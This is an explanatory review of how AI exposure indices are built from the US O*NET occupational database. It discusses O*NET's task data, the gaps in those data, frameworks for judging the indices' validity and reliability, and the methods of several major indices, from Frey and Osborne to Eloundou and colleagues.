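# AI exposure indices and O*NET: how valid are scores built on a job database made for other uses?

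## Exposure scores, O*NET and the meaning of validity

An AI exposure index is a set of scores that estimate how much of each occupation's work artificial intelligence could do or speed up. Economists published the first indices in the 2010s, with machine learning and robots in mind, and many more followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most take their descriptions of work from the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a US Department of Labor database that describes about 900 occupations. The department built O*NET for career guidance, job placement and workforce planning. Exposure researchers borrowed it because it covers most of the US economy in a single format and is free for anyone to use.

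The most cited figures come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), by a team mostly from OpenAI. The paper estimates that about 80% of US workers are in occupations where at least 10% of the tasks are exposed to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and about 19% are in occupations where at least half of the tasks are. A task counted as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs for it with no loss of quality. Tasks that needed the extra software counted half as much.

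To produce numbers like these, a rater (a person or a language model) scores each task in the database by a rubric, a set of written rules. The researchers average the task scores within each occupation, then use government employment statistics to count the people who work in it. Nobody observes workers at any stage, so the 19% are people whose occupation, as O*NET describes it, scored above a cutoff.

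Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum all use task-based exposure frameworks to describe which workers AI may affect. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced the use of the 2023 scores in later studies by universities, AI companies and governments, and found that these studies often left out the original paper's warnings. Researchers also compare exposure across countries. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), gives the share of jobs with high exposure as 5.5% in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones.

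### Exposure, adoption, productivity and job loss

Being exposed to AI is different from using it or losing a job to it, though readers of headlines about exposed workers easily confuse them. Customer service representatives, for example, write up a record of each call. This task is exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. Adoption starts when representatives use a model for it, which a privacy rule or an old call-centre system may prevent for years. Productivity rises if they use the time saved to take more calls or handle them better, but it may not rise if they spend that time correcting the model's notes. Jobs disappear only if the employer then handles its calls with fewer people, and if cheaper service and new duties don't bring in enough work to make up the difference.

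Eloundou and her co-authors defined exposure as a proxy for potential economic impact, without distinguishing whether AI would help or replace the worker, and they warned that technical feasibility doesn't guarantee higher productivity or automation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues make the point more harshly in their review, arguing that the prevailing measures capture whether AI could automate a task but leave out the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether and how fast anyone adopts it.

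Each later step therefore needs its own evidence. In the productivity experiments collected by the same review, controlled trials, which give an AI tool to some participants and not others, mostly find gains of 20–60%. Field experiments in working organisations find gains of 15–30%, and studies of ordinary roll-outs generally find less. The reviewers attribute the smaller gains in settings closer to normal work to the difficulty of fitting the tools into it. The effect of a productivity gain on employment depends on whether the machine replaces the worker or works alongside them. The reviewers' examples are self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable.

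Mouchel and colleagues found people using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for some tasks that their own index had scored as unexposed, so the four do not form a funnel in which everything workers adopt is also exposed. Most of these tasks involved some drafting or documentation, but most of the time went on other work, so AI was useful without coming close to halving the total time. People may therefore still use AI quite a lot for tasks that score low on an index of this kind.

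### The task view of work

Almost all of these indices treat a job as a bundle of tasks and assume that machines take over tasks but seldom whole jobs. The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out this idea in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Computers at that time could only follow explicit rules, so they replaced people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and made people more productive in tasks for which nobody could write down the rules, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading a client. To test this, the economists took much of their data on what each occupation involved from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the government handbook that O*NET replaced.

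Language models can draft a persuasive letter without anyone having written the rules for it, so whether a task is routine no longer determines whether a computer can do it. Researchers still analyze work task by task, but they now ask whether AI could do each task or speed it up.

Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged a risk in that choice. Nobody knows how far an occupation can be broken down into separate tasks. Competent work may depend on skills that no list mentions, and one task may have to wait for another, so that speeding up the first saves little time overall. They wrote that if the breakdown into tasks misrepresents how people do most of their work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

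### How O*NET describes an occupation

O*NET describes occupations, which are broader than jobs. *The Content Model* (2010), a chapter of an official review of the database by the National Research Council, gives the example of the commercial aircraft pilot, an occupation that includes many different jobs, depending on the employer, the type of aircraft and the purpose of the flight. The O*NET taxonomy has 1,016 occupation titles, 923 of them with data. The others are mostly military occupations and leftover categories with "all other" in their names.

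Every O*NET occupation has a code based on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), which federal agencies use when they count jobs and wages. In 43-4051.00, the code for customer service representatives, the digits before the point are the SOC code, and the two after it mark subdivisions that only O*NET makes. Managers who develop biofuel technology, for example, are 11-9041.01, a subdivision of architectural and engineering managers. Researchers can use these codes to match task scores to data on millions of workers. The match is imperfect because O*NET and the employment surveys use somewhat different sets of occupations. Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics have published a method for matching them, but acknowledge that there is no single right way to do it.

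The core of the database, for most exposure research, is its list of task statements. A task statement is a one-sentence description of something that workers in one occupation do. According to O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), version 30.2 contains 18,796 of them, or about 20 for each occupation. Three examples show the range:

- Customer service representatives: "Refer unresolved customer grievances to designated departments for further investigation."
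- Shuttle drivers and chauffeurs: "Regulate heating, lighting, and ventilation systems for passenger comfort."
- Cardiologists: "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements."

O*NET's *Task Statements* assigns each task to exactly one occupation, so a task shared by two occupations appears twice. For example, "involve parent volunteers and older students in children's activities" is listed for both kindergarten teachers and elementary school teachers, under different task numbers. Researchers therefore often speak of occupation–task pairs. The list also changes from release to release. Eloundou's team worked with 19,265 tasks from version 27.2, while version 31.0 has 18,838.

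For most occupations, the National Center for O*NET Development, which maintains the database, asks people who do the work to rate the tasks. They say whether a task is relevant to their job, how important it is on a five-point scale, and how often they do it, in seven classes from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more". They don't say how many minutes it takes. In version 30.2, about 60 drivers rated one shuttle-driver task. All of them called it relevant, its mean importance was 4.84, and 83% said they did it daily.

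O*NET uses the ratings to sort tasks into two groups. A task is core if at least 67% of respondents call it relevant and its mean importance is 3.0 or higher; otherwise it is supplemental. A supplemental task can therefore have a higher importance rating than a core one. In *Shuttle Drivers and Chauffeurs*, telling passengers about local sights and restaurants is a core task with an importance of 62 out of 100, while collecting fares scores 73 but is supplemental, presumably because many drivers never handle a fare. Several indices give core tasks double weight, so the distinction affects their scores. Some occupations have no ratings to weight by. Analysts wrote the current task statements for cardiologists in late 2025, and the sample entries in the data dictionary have no ratings from working cardiologists.

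O*NET groups similar tasks across occupations into 2,087 detailed work activities, which nest inside 332 intermediate activities, which nest inside 41 general ones. Eloundou's team used one detailed activity, "Execute sales or other financial transactions," to show how this grouping can hide differences between tasks. Gambling cage workers do it when they cash a patron's check at the counter, and online merchants do it when they e-mail a customer to confirm a purchase. O*NET also lists the activity for customer service representatives. A rater who scores the activity once for all occupations has to give cashing the check and sending the e-mail the same score.

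O*NET also describes workers, using a fixed set of 52 abilities such as oral comprehension and near vision. Trained analysts rate each ability for its importance to the occupation and for the level the occupation requires. Each sample rating in the data dictionary comes from eight analysts. Some exposure indices start from abilities because every occupation has ratings on the same 52, which makes occupations easy to compare. But abilities describe the work only indirectly. Speech clarity, for example, matters to both a call-centre agent and a chauffeur, and a rater can learn very little from it about what either of them does.

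All this detail describes occupations on average. The entry for customer service representatives lists 13 tasks and covers 2.8 million employees, including those in insurance offices and electricity companies.

### Validity and reliability

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, a joint handbook of three American professional associations, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. Testing specialists stopped describing tests as simply valid or invalid decades ago. A reading test may be valid for placing children in the right class but not for ranking their teachers, even though both uses rely on the same scores.

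Two psychometricians shaped this view. Samuel Messick argued that judging a score's validity means considering the consequences of using it as well as its meaning. Michael Kane turned the idea into a procedure of writing out each step of reasoning from the observed answers to the final decision, then looking for evidence on each step, starting with the doubtful ones. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach later applied the approach to computational systems, many of which score something nobody can observe directly, such as creditworthiness. Exposure cannot be observed directly either. Mouchel and colleagues apply the argument to exposure indices and conclude that the makers of an index must show that it is valid rather than assume it.

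Reliability is narrower than validity. A measure is reliable if it gives the same score each time it is applied to the same thing, for example when two raters agree or when one rater gives the same score a month later. Most uses require reliability, but it is never enough. A rater who marked every task containing the word "e-mail" as exposed, and no others, would be perfectly reliable, but most of the ratings would be wrong.

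The two ideas matter because people use the same exposure scores for very different purposes. Eloundou's team wanted to know whether language models could affect enough of the economy to count as a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine. The scores can be rough for that purpose, provided that the errors for individual occupations aren't all in the same direction. According to Lund and colleagues, policymakers now use the scores to ask which workers need protection and which regions are at risk. For these questions, an error in one occupation matters a good deal, and the answers also depend on adoption and employers' decisions, which the scores don't measure. Evidence that is sufficient for the first use could therefore provide almost no support for the second.

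Written out in Kane's manner, the case for an exposure index built on O*NET has five links, and the evidence bears on them in this order:

1. Does the content cover the work? The task statements have to describe what people in the occupation do now, including the parts that are hard to put in a sentence.
2. Do raters do what the index assumes? A rater who is supposed to estimate time saved may in practice respond to whether a statement sounds like office work.
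3. Do rival measures agree? If two indices both claim to measure exposure and rank occupations differently, at least one of them is measuring something else.
4. Do the scores track use and outcomes? This is the hardest evidence to read, because exposure is neither adoption nor job loss. A task that nobody does with AI may be one that AI can't help with, or one where nobody has tried.
5. What follows from using the scores? If an agency hands out retraining money by a cut-off, a few points of error decide whether a whole occupation gets any.

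## What O*NET was built for and what its task data leave out

### Origins and stated uses

Whether the task statements cover the work people do depends partly on why the Department of Labor collected them. O*NET's predecessor, the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, first appeared in 1939. The US Employment Service, a national network of public job offices, compiled it so that all its offices could use the same titles and descriptions to match job seekers to vacancies. The last revision, in 1991, covered more than 12,000 titles. According to the National Research Council, trained analysts visited workplaces, interviewed workers and watched them work. Federal regulations still cite the dictionary in 23 places, including rules on disability benefits.

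The descriptions in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles were detailed but hard to compare, because analysts wrote each one for a single title. In 1990 the labor secretary convened an advisory panel, which proposed an electronic replacement. The panel thought the replacement should above all identify transferable skills, which workers can take from one occupation to another. The contractors who built the prototype concentrated on descriptors that apply to every occupation, such as abilities, and gave less attention to occupation-specific ones such as tasks. The Labor Department launched O*NET in 1998, at first with data carried over from the dictionary, and began the main survey of workers in 2001. Exposure researchers mostly use the task statements, which the prototype's designers emphasized less.

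In its 2024 application to continue its surveys, the O*NET program listed its main users as people choosing careers, public agencies deciding which training to fund, schools and colleges, and employers making staffing and training decisions. A federal workforce law requires the labor secretary to maintain information on skill trends by occupation and industry, and O*NET is the main way of collecting it. The program also runs a questionnaire that matches people's interests to careers and a tool that helps veterans find civilian equivalents of their military jobs.

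The application also lists research as a use. One example is a study by the District of Columbia's planning office, which combined O*NET with census data to estimate which residents were at risk of losing their jobs in the pandemic. An exposure index is a similar use, so the objection that researchers are misusing O*NET goes too far. But someone estimating whether AI could halve the time a task takes, with no loss of quality, needs to know how many minutes the task takes and how accurately a worker has to do it, details that someone choosing a career does not need.

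### How the task data are collected

Under O*NET's procedures, analysts write the task statements mainly from internet sources, because this is quicker and cheaper than surveying workers. Workers then rate the statements and suggest missing tasks.

To find those workers, the survey contractor, RTI International, starts from a commercial list of about 18 million US workplaces and government statistics on which industries employ each occupation. It samples workplaces and asks each one about up to ten occupations, stopping once the employer confirms that it has workers in five. It then selects at most 20 employees per workplace and at most eight in any one occupation. O*NET's sampling plan requires the chosen industries to cover at least half of an occupation's workers, so RTI doesn't look for the few bricklayers who work in hospitals, for example. The program tested this shortcut on 18 occupations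 and found no systematic difference between estimates with 50% and 80% coverage.

Each worker gets the task list for their occupation and one of three questionnaires, on knowledge, work activities or working conditions. RTI aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire and accepts 15. Since everyone in an occupation gets the same task list, the task ratings normally come from about 60 people, and at least 45. Workers say whether each task is part of their job, and only those who say yes rate its frequency. Statisticians then weight the answers to match the mix of industries that employ the occupation's workers.

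For about a quarter of occupations, mostly small, new or hard to reach, the program instead surveys experts with at least five years' experience as workers, trainers or supervisors in the occupation, usually found through professional associations. The National Research Council considered this method less rigorous than random sampling, but the program is using it more because response rates have fallen. Overall, 68% of workplaces and 63% of selected employees have taken part since 2001, but only 39% and 48% did in 2020–2022. Multiplied together, the recent rates imply that the survey reaches fewer than one in five of the workers it aims for. The program expects experts to cover as much as 40% of occupations by 2027.

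The program designed the survey to show whether two occupations differ, and 60 respondents are enough for that. A sample that size is less useful for classifying tasks near a cutoff, because the margin of error around the 67% relevance threshold for core tasks is about plus or minus 12 percentage points. A different sample could easily have put a task close to the threshold on the other side, which would have changed its weight in the indices that count core tasks double.

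The age of O*NET's data varies by occupation because each annual update covers only some occupations. The program expected about 18,200 workers to take part between March 2024 and February 2027. At 60 workers per occupation, that would cover about 300 occupations in three years, so updating every occupation surveyed through workplaces would take roughly five to seven years. In May 2023, 70 of the 923 occupations were still waiting for their first comprehensive update. O*NET's *Task Ratings* gives the date, source and sample size of each rating, so researchers can check how old it is.

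### The 2010 review and what has changed since

The most thorough outside assessment of O*NET is the National Research Council's *A Database for a Changing Economy* (2010), which has a chapter on research uses. The panel was positive overall. It knew of no other current US source that comprehensively measured what workers do, and it described how economists had used O*NET to study computerization, immigration and offshoring. One of these studies produced an estimate very similar in form to an AI exposure estimate. The economist Alan Blinder classified occupations by whether the work had to be done in person, and concluded that 22–29% of US jobs were or would be potentially offshorable within one or two decades.

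Most of the faults the panel found were in the general descriptors. "Problem solving", for example, appeared on four separate questionnaires, so researchers had to pick one version or combine several. The panel also doubted that some items measured one definite thing. To rate a skill called "systems evaluation", respondents placed their occupation on a scale whose examples included understanding why a client is unhappy with a product (level 4) and evaluating the performance of a computer system (level 6). The panel saw no reason to rank one above the other. These faults matter more for exposure indices built on abilities or skills than for those built on tasks.

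On a fixed budget, the department has to trade off sample size, occupational detail and how often it updates the data. The panel found little evidence that it had weighed these choices carefully, a criticism that applies to the task data as well. The department had given priority to keeping all 277 questions, many of which require two ratings. Dropping the redundant ones would have freed money for larger samples or fresher data.

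The sociologist Michael Handel wrote a paper for the panel on the strengths and limitations of O*NET's content model, and published an article under the same title in 2016. He had also designed a survey that recorded job tasks worker by worker, so researchers could see differences within an occupation. The panel recognized this advantage, but regarded the survey, and a later one at Princeton that borrowed many of its questions, as pilots. Both had small samples, and nobody planned to repeat them regularly.

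The program has since fixed some of the faults. In 2010 researchers had to request older versions of the database, but now they can download them, which makes it easier to study change over time. *O*NET Level Scale Anchor Updates*, a report by the contractor HumRRO, describes a review of 222 of the examples that mark levels on the rating scales. HumRRO rewrote 60 of them, the first changes since the mid-1990s. The review covered the knowledge and work activity scales but not the skill scales, which include "systems evaluation." Different workers still fill in the three questionnaires, and the program still publishes no figures for subgroups within an occupation.

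### Estimating time from frequency

The panel had no reason to look for everything an exposure index would need. The most obvious gap is that O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take. Speeding up a task that takes half the working day matters far more than speeding up one that takes five minutes.

Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, try to fill this gap with the frequency ratings. Their method has three steps:

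1. They work out how often all workers in the occupation do the task, including those who never do it. If a share R of workers call the task relevant, and a share F of those choose a given frequency class, then R × F of all workers are in that class. The remaining 1 − R do the task zero times a year.
2. They turn the classes into yearly counts. The seven frequency classes become 1, 4, 24, 104, 260, 780 and 2,080 times a year. "Daily" is 260 because there are about 260 working days in a year. The average count for a task, μ, is R multiplied by the sum of F × count over the seven classes. If 80% of workers do a task, half of them daily and half in the class worth 24, then μ = 0.8 × (0.5 × 260 + 0.5 × 24), or about 114 times a year.
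3. They divide each task's count by the total for the occupation, so that the shares add up to 100%.

Their worked example is farm labor contractors, who supply crews to farms and have seven rated tasks:

| Task (shortened) | Times a year | Share of work |
|---|---|---|
| Supervise contracted employees | 471 | 24.1% |
| Employ foremen to deal with workers | 354 | 18.1% |
| Pay wages | 343 | 17.5% |
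| Provide food, water and sanitation | 287 | 14.6% |
| Recruit and hire workers | 246 | 12.6% |
| Furnish tools | 142 | 7.3% |
| Direct and transport workers to sites | 116 | 5.9% |

A simple average would give each task 14.3%. The new shares look more realistic, but they are shares of time only if one occurrence of every task takes the same amount of time. A task's true share is μ × d divided by the sum of μ × d over all the tasks, where d is the duration of one occurrence. O*NET has no data on d, so Bouquet and Sheffi set it to 1 for every task. Supervising a crew all day therefore counts the same as handing out tools once. If each trip to a work site took four times as long as one occurrence of any other task, transport's share would rise from 5.9% to about 20%.

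Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their method may underweight long tasks that people do rarely. To test how much this matters, they recompute the shares assuming that non-routine tasks take longer than routine ones. The original shares explain 86% of the variation in the new ones if non-routine tasks take twice as long, and 56% if they take five times as long. They argue that frequency matters more than duration because it ranges from 1 to 2,080 times a year, while durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. This last assumption seems wrong for many jobs. For example, a shuttle driver can adjust the heating in a few seconds, while a trip to the airport may take an hour. The test also lengthens all non-routine tasks by the same factor, so it shows little about the effect of other differences in duration. The results also depend on how frequencies are converted to yearly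 counts. With a more aggressive set of counts, the original shares explain only 67% of the variation, although tasks keep nearly the same order.

Bouquet and Sheffi also check the shares against wages. Occupations whose work is concentrated in a few tasks, by their measure, pay about 6% more per standard deviation of concentration. The relationship turns negative when O*NET's importance ratings are used as weights. This suggests that frequency captures something importance doesn't, but many things affect wages, so the wage result is weak evidence that the shares measure time. Bouquet and Sheffi say the first priority is to calibrate durations with time-use surveys.

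Even rough estimates of each task's share of the work change the results. On average, three tasks make up about 31% of an occupation's work. Using the exposure classes from *GPTs are GPTs*, Bouquet and Sheffi find that tasks exposed only with added software account for 42% of work by volume but 51% of the wage bill. The method also needs frequency and relevance ratings, which O*NET 29.0 had for only about 12,500 of some 18,000 tasks. Of these, 11,775 tasks in 661 occupations passed the quality checks.

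### Other gaps in the task data

Eloundou's rubric doesn't allow any loss of quality, but neither O*NET's task statements nor its ratings specify how good the work has to be. For example, one of the cardiologists' tasks is "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements". A rater who imagines a rough first estimate might well call it exposed, while one who imagines a figure that decides whether a patient has surgery might not.

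Task statements also differ in how much work they cover. "Furnish tools for employee use" is one duty, while the contractors' task of employing foremen includes recruiting, hiring, instructing, assigning tasks and enforcing rules, yet each gets one score. In a simple average, each of the contractors' seven tasks counts for 14% of the occupation's score, so one doubtful rating moves that score four times as much as it would in an occupation with 28 tasks.

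The task list doesn't show how tasks depend on one another. Software might prepare the contractors' payroll in minutes, but only after someone has recorded who worked and for how long, which is part of supervising the crew. Putka, Voss and Lewis (2026), in *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System*, point out that most studies ignore such links, and instead score each task separately and add up the scores. Their review, written for the National Center for O*NET Development, where Lewis works, also proposes a set of AI indices for the database.

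They also criticize exposure research for focusing on tasks and ignoring what industrial psychologists call contextual performance. This is behavior outside a worker's main duties that keeps an organization running, such as helping a new colleague with a difficult caller. They expect AI to affect this kind of work much less than listed tasks, which would mean that existing indices overstate exposure. This is a reasonable guess, but they offer no measurements. Task lists also leave out tacit knowledge. A shuttle driver may learn which hotel entrance to avoid at checkout time, but nobody would think to list that as a task.

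Each occupation has one set of ratings, although surveys of individual workers find that people with the same occupation often do different things. The program warns that its estimates may miss some of the ways a job varies between industries. In the contractors' table, for example, the estimate that paying wages makes up 17.5% of the work has a standard error of 7.3 points, so the 95% range runs from about 3% to 32%. Some of that range is due to the small sample, but some is presumably real variation, since some contractors pay their crews every day and others every week or two.

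New work reaches the list slowly. Klein, Pontikes and colleagues (2025) describe the process in *Identification of Emerging Tasks in the O*NET System*. Workers write in tasks that the questionnaire lacks, and analysts review the suggestions, now with some help from language-processing software. The center publishes the approved ones as "emerging tasks" and includes them in later surveys. The emerging tasks in O*NET 29.2 include "Communicate financial reports and budgets to stakeholders", added for budget analysts in August 2024, though they had surely done this for decades. A July 2016 revision in the same file adds menus to what event planners arrange. If customer service representatives now spend part of their day checking replies drafted by a chatbot, that work must go through the same process before raters see it in the main list.

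The survey covers only US workplaces, but researchers also use it to describe jobs abroad. The National Research Council mentions a 2009 study that applied O*NET measures to many OECD countries. This assumes that people in the same occupation do much the same work everywhere. A bank clerk whose customers bring paper forms to the counter has different tasks from one whose customers use an app. Germany and Britain have run their own surveys of what workers do, but comparing them with O*NET isn't simple because they use different questions.

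### The alternatives to O*NET

Any list of tasks would have some of these gaps, so the case for O*NET depends largely on the alternatives. According to the 2024 application, there is no real substitute. Federal personnel and military data cover only the government's own jobs. Private job analyses describe particular employers, use different categories and aren't open to the public. O*NET has none of these limits, and anyone can download the version used for a published score and check the result. Of the 19 main studies that Putka and colleagues reviewed, 16 used O*NET.

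Putka and colleagues call O*NET a gold standard because its information comes from workers and goes through quality control. This is true of most of the ratings but less true of the task statements, which analysts write mostly from online sources. In an exposure study, the rater usually sees only the statements. Even so, their wording has been checked with people who do the job, unlike most descriptions of work.

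Job advertisements are the most popular alternative to O*NET. Putka and colleagues see them as closer to marketing than to a systematic description of a job. Employers write them to attract applicants, and no common standard governs what they include. An advertisement may leave out the dull parts of a job, for example, and these could be the parts that AI can do. The reviewers found no recent study that clearly addressed whether advertisements have the features of a sound job description, and they suggest using a language model to check a large sample.

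They also concede that advertisements show differences between jobs in the same occupation and change as soon as employers' demands do. The O*NET program already uses advertisements to track such changes. It searches job postings for the software that employers ask for and updates its list of "hot technologies" every quarter.

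## How the main exposure indices are built

An exposure index can start from O*NET's ability ratings, work activities or task statements. None of these describes what AI can do, so researchers have to get that judgment elsewhere and use a formula to combine many small judgments into one score per occupation. Five teams made these choices differently between 2013 and 2023, and their results for the same occupation can be far apart. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) gave mathematicians as an example of workers whom computers were unlikely to replace, because the work takes creativity. Ten years later, Eloundou's human raters classed all of mathematicians' tasks as exposed to a language model with added software. Frey and Osborne asked whether a machine could take over the whole occupation, while Eloundou's team asked whether it could save time, a difference that readers could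 easily miss if they saw only the two rankings.

### Frey and Osborne: whole occupations

Frey and Osborne used the 2010 version of O*NET to estimate the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They first read the task lists and job descriptions of 70 occupations with a group of machine-learning researchers. They labeled an occupation 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 otherwise. To limit guesswork, they labeled only the occupations they felt most sure about.

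For the other 632 they relied on nine O*NET variables that matched what engineers still found hard to automate. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others stood for social intelligence. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones, to predict the labels from the nine ratings. The classifier turns an occupation's ratings into a number f, and f into a probability:

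P = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

An f of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Occupations with similar ratings get similar values of f. If an occupation resembles none of the 70 examples, its f moves towards zero, so a probability near 50% may mean a medium risk or only that the examples included nothing similar.

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of computerisation was above 0.7. These occupations had 47% of US employment, which became the best-known figure in the field. Frey and Osborne described the jobs as potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and did not estimate how many employers would actually automate. The figure counts everyone in a high-risk occupation, whatever tasks they do. A reply based on workers' own reports of their tasks put the share at about 9%.

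To check the method, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the 70 labeled occupations and predicted the labels of the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. Given one occupation labeled automatable and one labeled not automatable, the classifier ranked the automatable one higher about 89% of the time. This is good evidence that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the O*NET ratings, but it doesn't show that the labels were right. The classifier probably did worse on the other 632 occupations, because Frey and Osborne had picked the clearest cases to label.

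Frey and Osborne acknowledged that nobody had gathered the O*NET data to measure whether machines could do a job. The ratings they used record how much of an ability a person needs for a job, on a scale marked with human examples. For manual dexterity, a low level is screwing in a light bulb, a medium level is packing oranges into crates as fast as possible, and a high level is open-heart surgery. They assumed that work gets harder for machines along the same scale. Their results for manual work fit this assumption poorly, because high-risk occupations had an average manual dexterity rating of 36, against 22 for low-risk ones. The social and creative ratings did follow the expected pattern. Persuasion, for example, averaged 48 in low-risk occupations and 32 in high-risk ones. But language models have made these ratings the least reliable guide to automation risk. Frey and Osborne expected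 computers to take over legal writing soon but not persuasion, and language models now draft both legal and persuasive text.

### Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock: work activities

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, scored parts of jobs rather than whole jobs. Their measure, suitability for machine learning, rates how well a piece of work suits programs that learn from examples. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had listed the relevant conditions a year earlier, including that the work should turn clear inputs into clear outputs and that large digital sets of past examples should exist.

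According to the Hoover Institution's *How Will Machine Learning Transform the Labor Market?*, the rubric has 23 questions with answers from 1 (very low suitability) to 5 (very high). The team applied it to about 2,060 detailed work activities. Ten people scored each activity, as the slides in *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce* explain, and the team recruited them through an online crowdsourcing platform. Each task took the scores of its activities, and each occupation's score was an average over its tasks, weighted by O*NET's importance ratings:

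occupation score = Σ (importance × task score) / Σ importance

The study found that most occupations include at least some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that machine learning could fully automate few occupations. It also found that employers would usually have to redesign jobs to benefit.

All this averaging gives occupations similar scores. In a summary by Eloundou and colleagues covering 750 occupations, scores on the five-point scale ranged from 2.60 to 3.55, and half fell between 2.84 and 3.12. Small changes in the crowd's answers to a few questions could therefore move an occupation past many others in the ranking.

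Scoring activities rather than tasks requires about 2,000 judgments instead of 18,000. But it assumes that tasks with a similar purpose are equally easy for a machine, an assumption O*NET's grouping was never meant to support. For example, gambling cage workers cashing checks and online merchants e-mailing customers get the same score.

### Felten, Raj and Seamans: abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans linked advances in AI to the 52 abilities that O*NET rates for every occupation, rather than to tasks. *AI and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 2019 version worked. Felten, Raj and Seamans took nine areas in which AI had progressed since 2010, such as image recognition and language modeling, from a project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization. Crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk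 judged how relevant each area was to each ability. *Occupational, Industry, and Geographic Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2021) extended the scores to industries and regions.

If A is an ability's total relevance to AI across all the areas, L is how prevalent the ability is in an occupation and I is how important it is, the occupation's score is:

score = Σ (A × L × I) / Σ (L × I), summed over the 52 abilities

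Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with A = 0.9 and manual dexterity with A = 0.1. If an occupation's weights (L × I) are 20 for comprehension and 5 for dexterity, its score is (20 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.1) / 25 = 0.74. With the weights reversed, its score is 0.26.

Seamans (2024) illustrates the index by comparing surgeons with meat packers. O*NET gives the two jobs similar ratings for manual dexterity, finger dexterity and a steady arm and hand. But surgeons also need reasoning and problem-solving abilities, which are closely linked to AI and matter little in meat packing. Meat packers are at the 2nd percentile of the index. Acemoglu and colleagues found that scores are generally high for managers, professionals and office staff and very low for service, production and construction workers.

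The method takes little work to update. A recent version covers ten AI areas and scores about 800 occupations using 520 crowd judgments, one for each pair of area and ability. After ChatGPT appeared, *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (Felten, Raj and Seamans, 2023) presented a version for language modeling alone. Telemarketers and university teachers of subjects such as literature, foreign languages and history were among the most exposed. Legal services and securities trading were the most exposed industries, and better-paid occupations tended to score higher.

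The ratings in O*NET record what a person must be able to do to work in an occupation. Using them in the index to show where AI would matter assumes that progress in, say, language modeling affects all work that requires verbal ability. Telemarketers and literature professors both rank at the top because their work depends on language, though the telemarketer may be reading a script and the professor may be leading a seminar. The formula includes no tasks, so nobody can check the score by asking which part of the professor's week AI would change.

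### Webb: patents

Michael Webb, an economist then at Stanford, used patents to measure what AI could do instead of asking people. According to Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt*, he extracted about 8,000 verb-object pairs from 16,400 AI patents. He then extracted the same kind of pairs from O*NET's task statements and counted how often each appeared in the patents. For example, the cardiologists' task "Calculate valve areas from blood flow velocity measurements" would yield "calculate area".

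An occupation's score is the average patent frequency of all the pairs in its tasks. Tasks that O*NET rates as more frequent, important and relevant get more weight:

score = Σ (task weight × summed patent frequency of the task's pairs) / Σ (task weight × number of pairs in the task)

Webb published the results as percentiles and built similar indices for robots and ordinary software from patents on those technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues found that his AI index rises strongly with wages. It shows very little exposure in office and sales occupations, while his software index shows a lot in both.

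Patents are dated public records, so the judgment about AI doesn't depend on raters' impressions. But it does depend on what companies choose to patent, and a patent doesn't show that an invention works well or that anybody sells it. Matching patents to tasks is the weaker part of the method. O*NET's analysts wrote task statements so that workers would recognize their own duties, and Webb needed the same wording to show whether two texts describe the same work. "Calculate area" could match an invention for measuring warehouse floors as easily as one for reading heart scans, and the method would miss an invention that does exactly what a cardiologist needs if its title used other words. *The Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) also notes limitations in this dictionary approach.

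### Eloundou and colleagues: time saved

Eloundou's team took the idea of a rubric from the machine-learning suitability work but replaced the 23 questions with a single test, halving the time at equal quality. The rubric has four classes:

| Class | When it applies | Examples given to raters |
|---|---|---|
| E0, not exposed | A chat interface can't halve the time, and the task doesn't qualify for another class, or it needs a lot of contact between people | Adjusting, cleaning or repairing faulty products |
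| E1, exposed directly | A chat interface such as ChatGPT is enough to halve the time | Translating a text, summarizing a medium-length document, writing code |
| E2, exposed with software | The model alone isn't enough, but it is "easy to imagine" software that would be | Searching an organization's records, suggesting live replies to a customer service agent |
| E3, exposed with images | The model also needs to view or create images | Reading text from PDFs, editing pictures to instructions |

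The team combined E3 with E2 in all its analyses. It told raters to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop, the usual software and any tools mentioned in the task. Raters also had to assume that the model could take in 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year unless the user supplied it.

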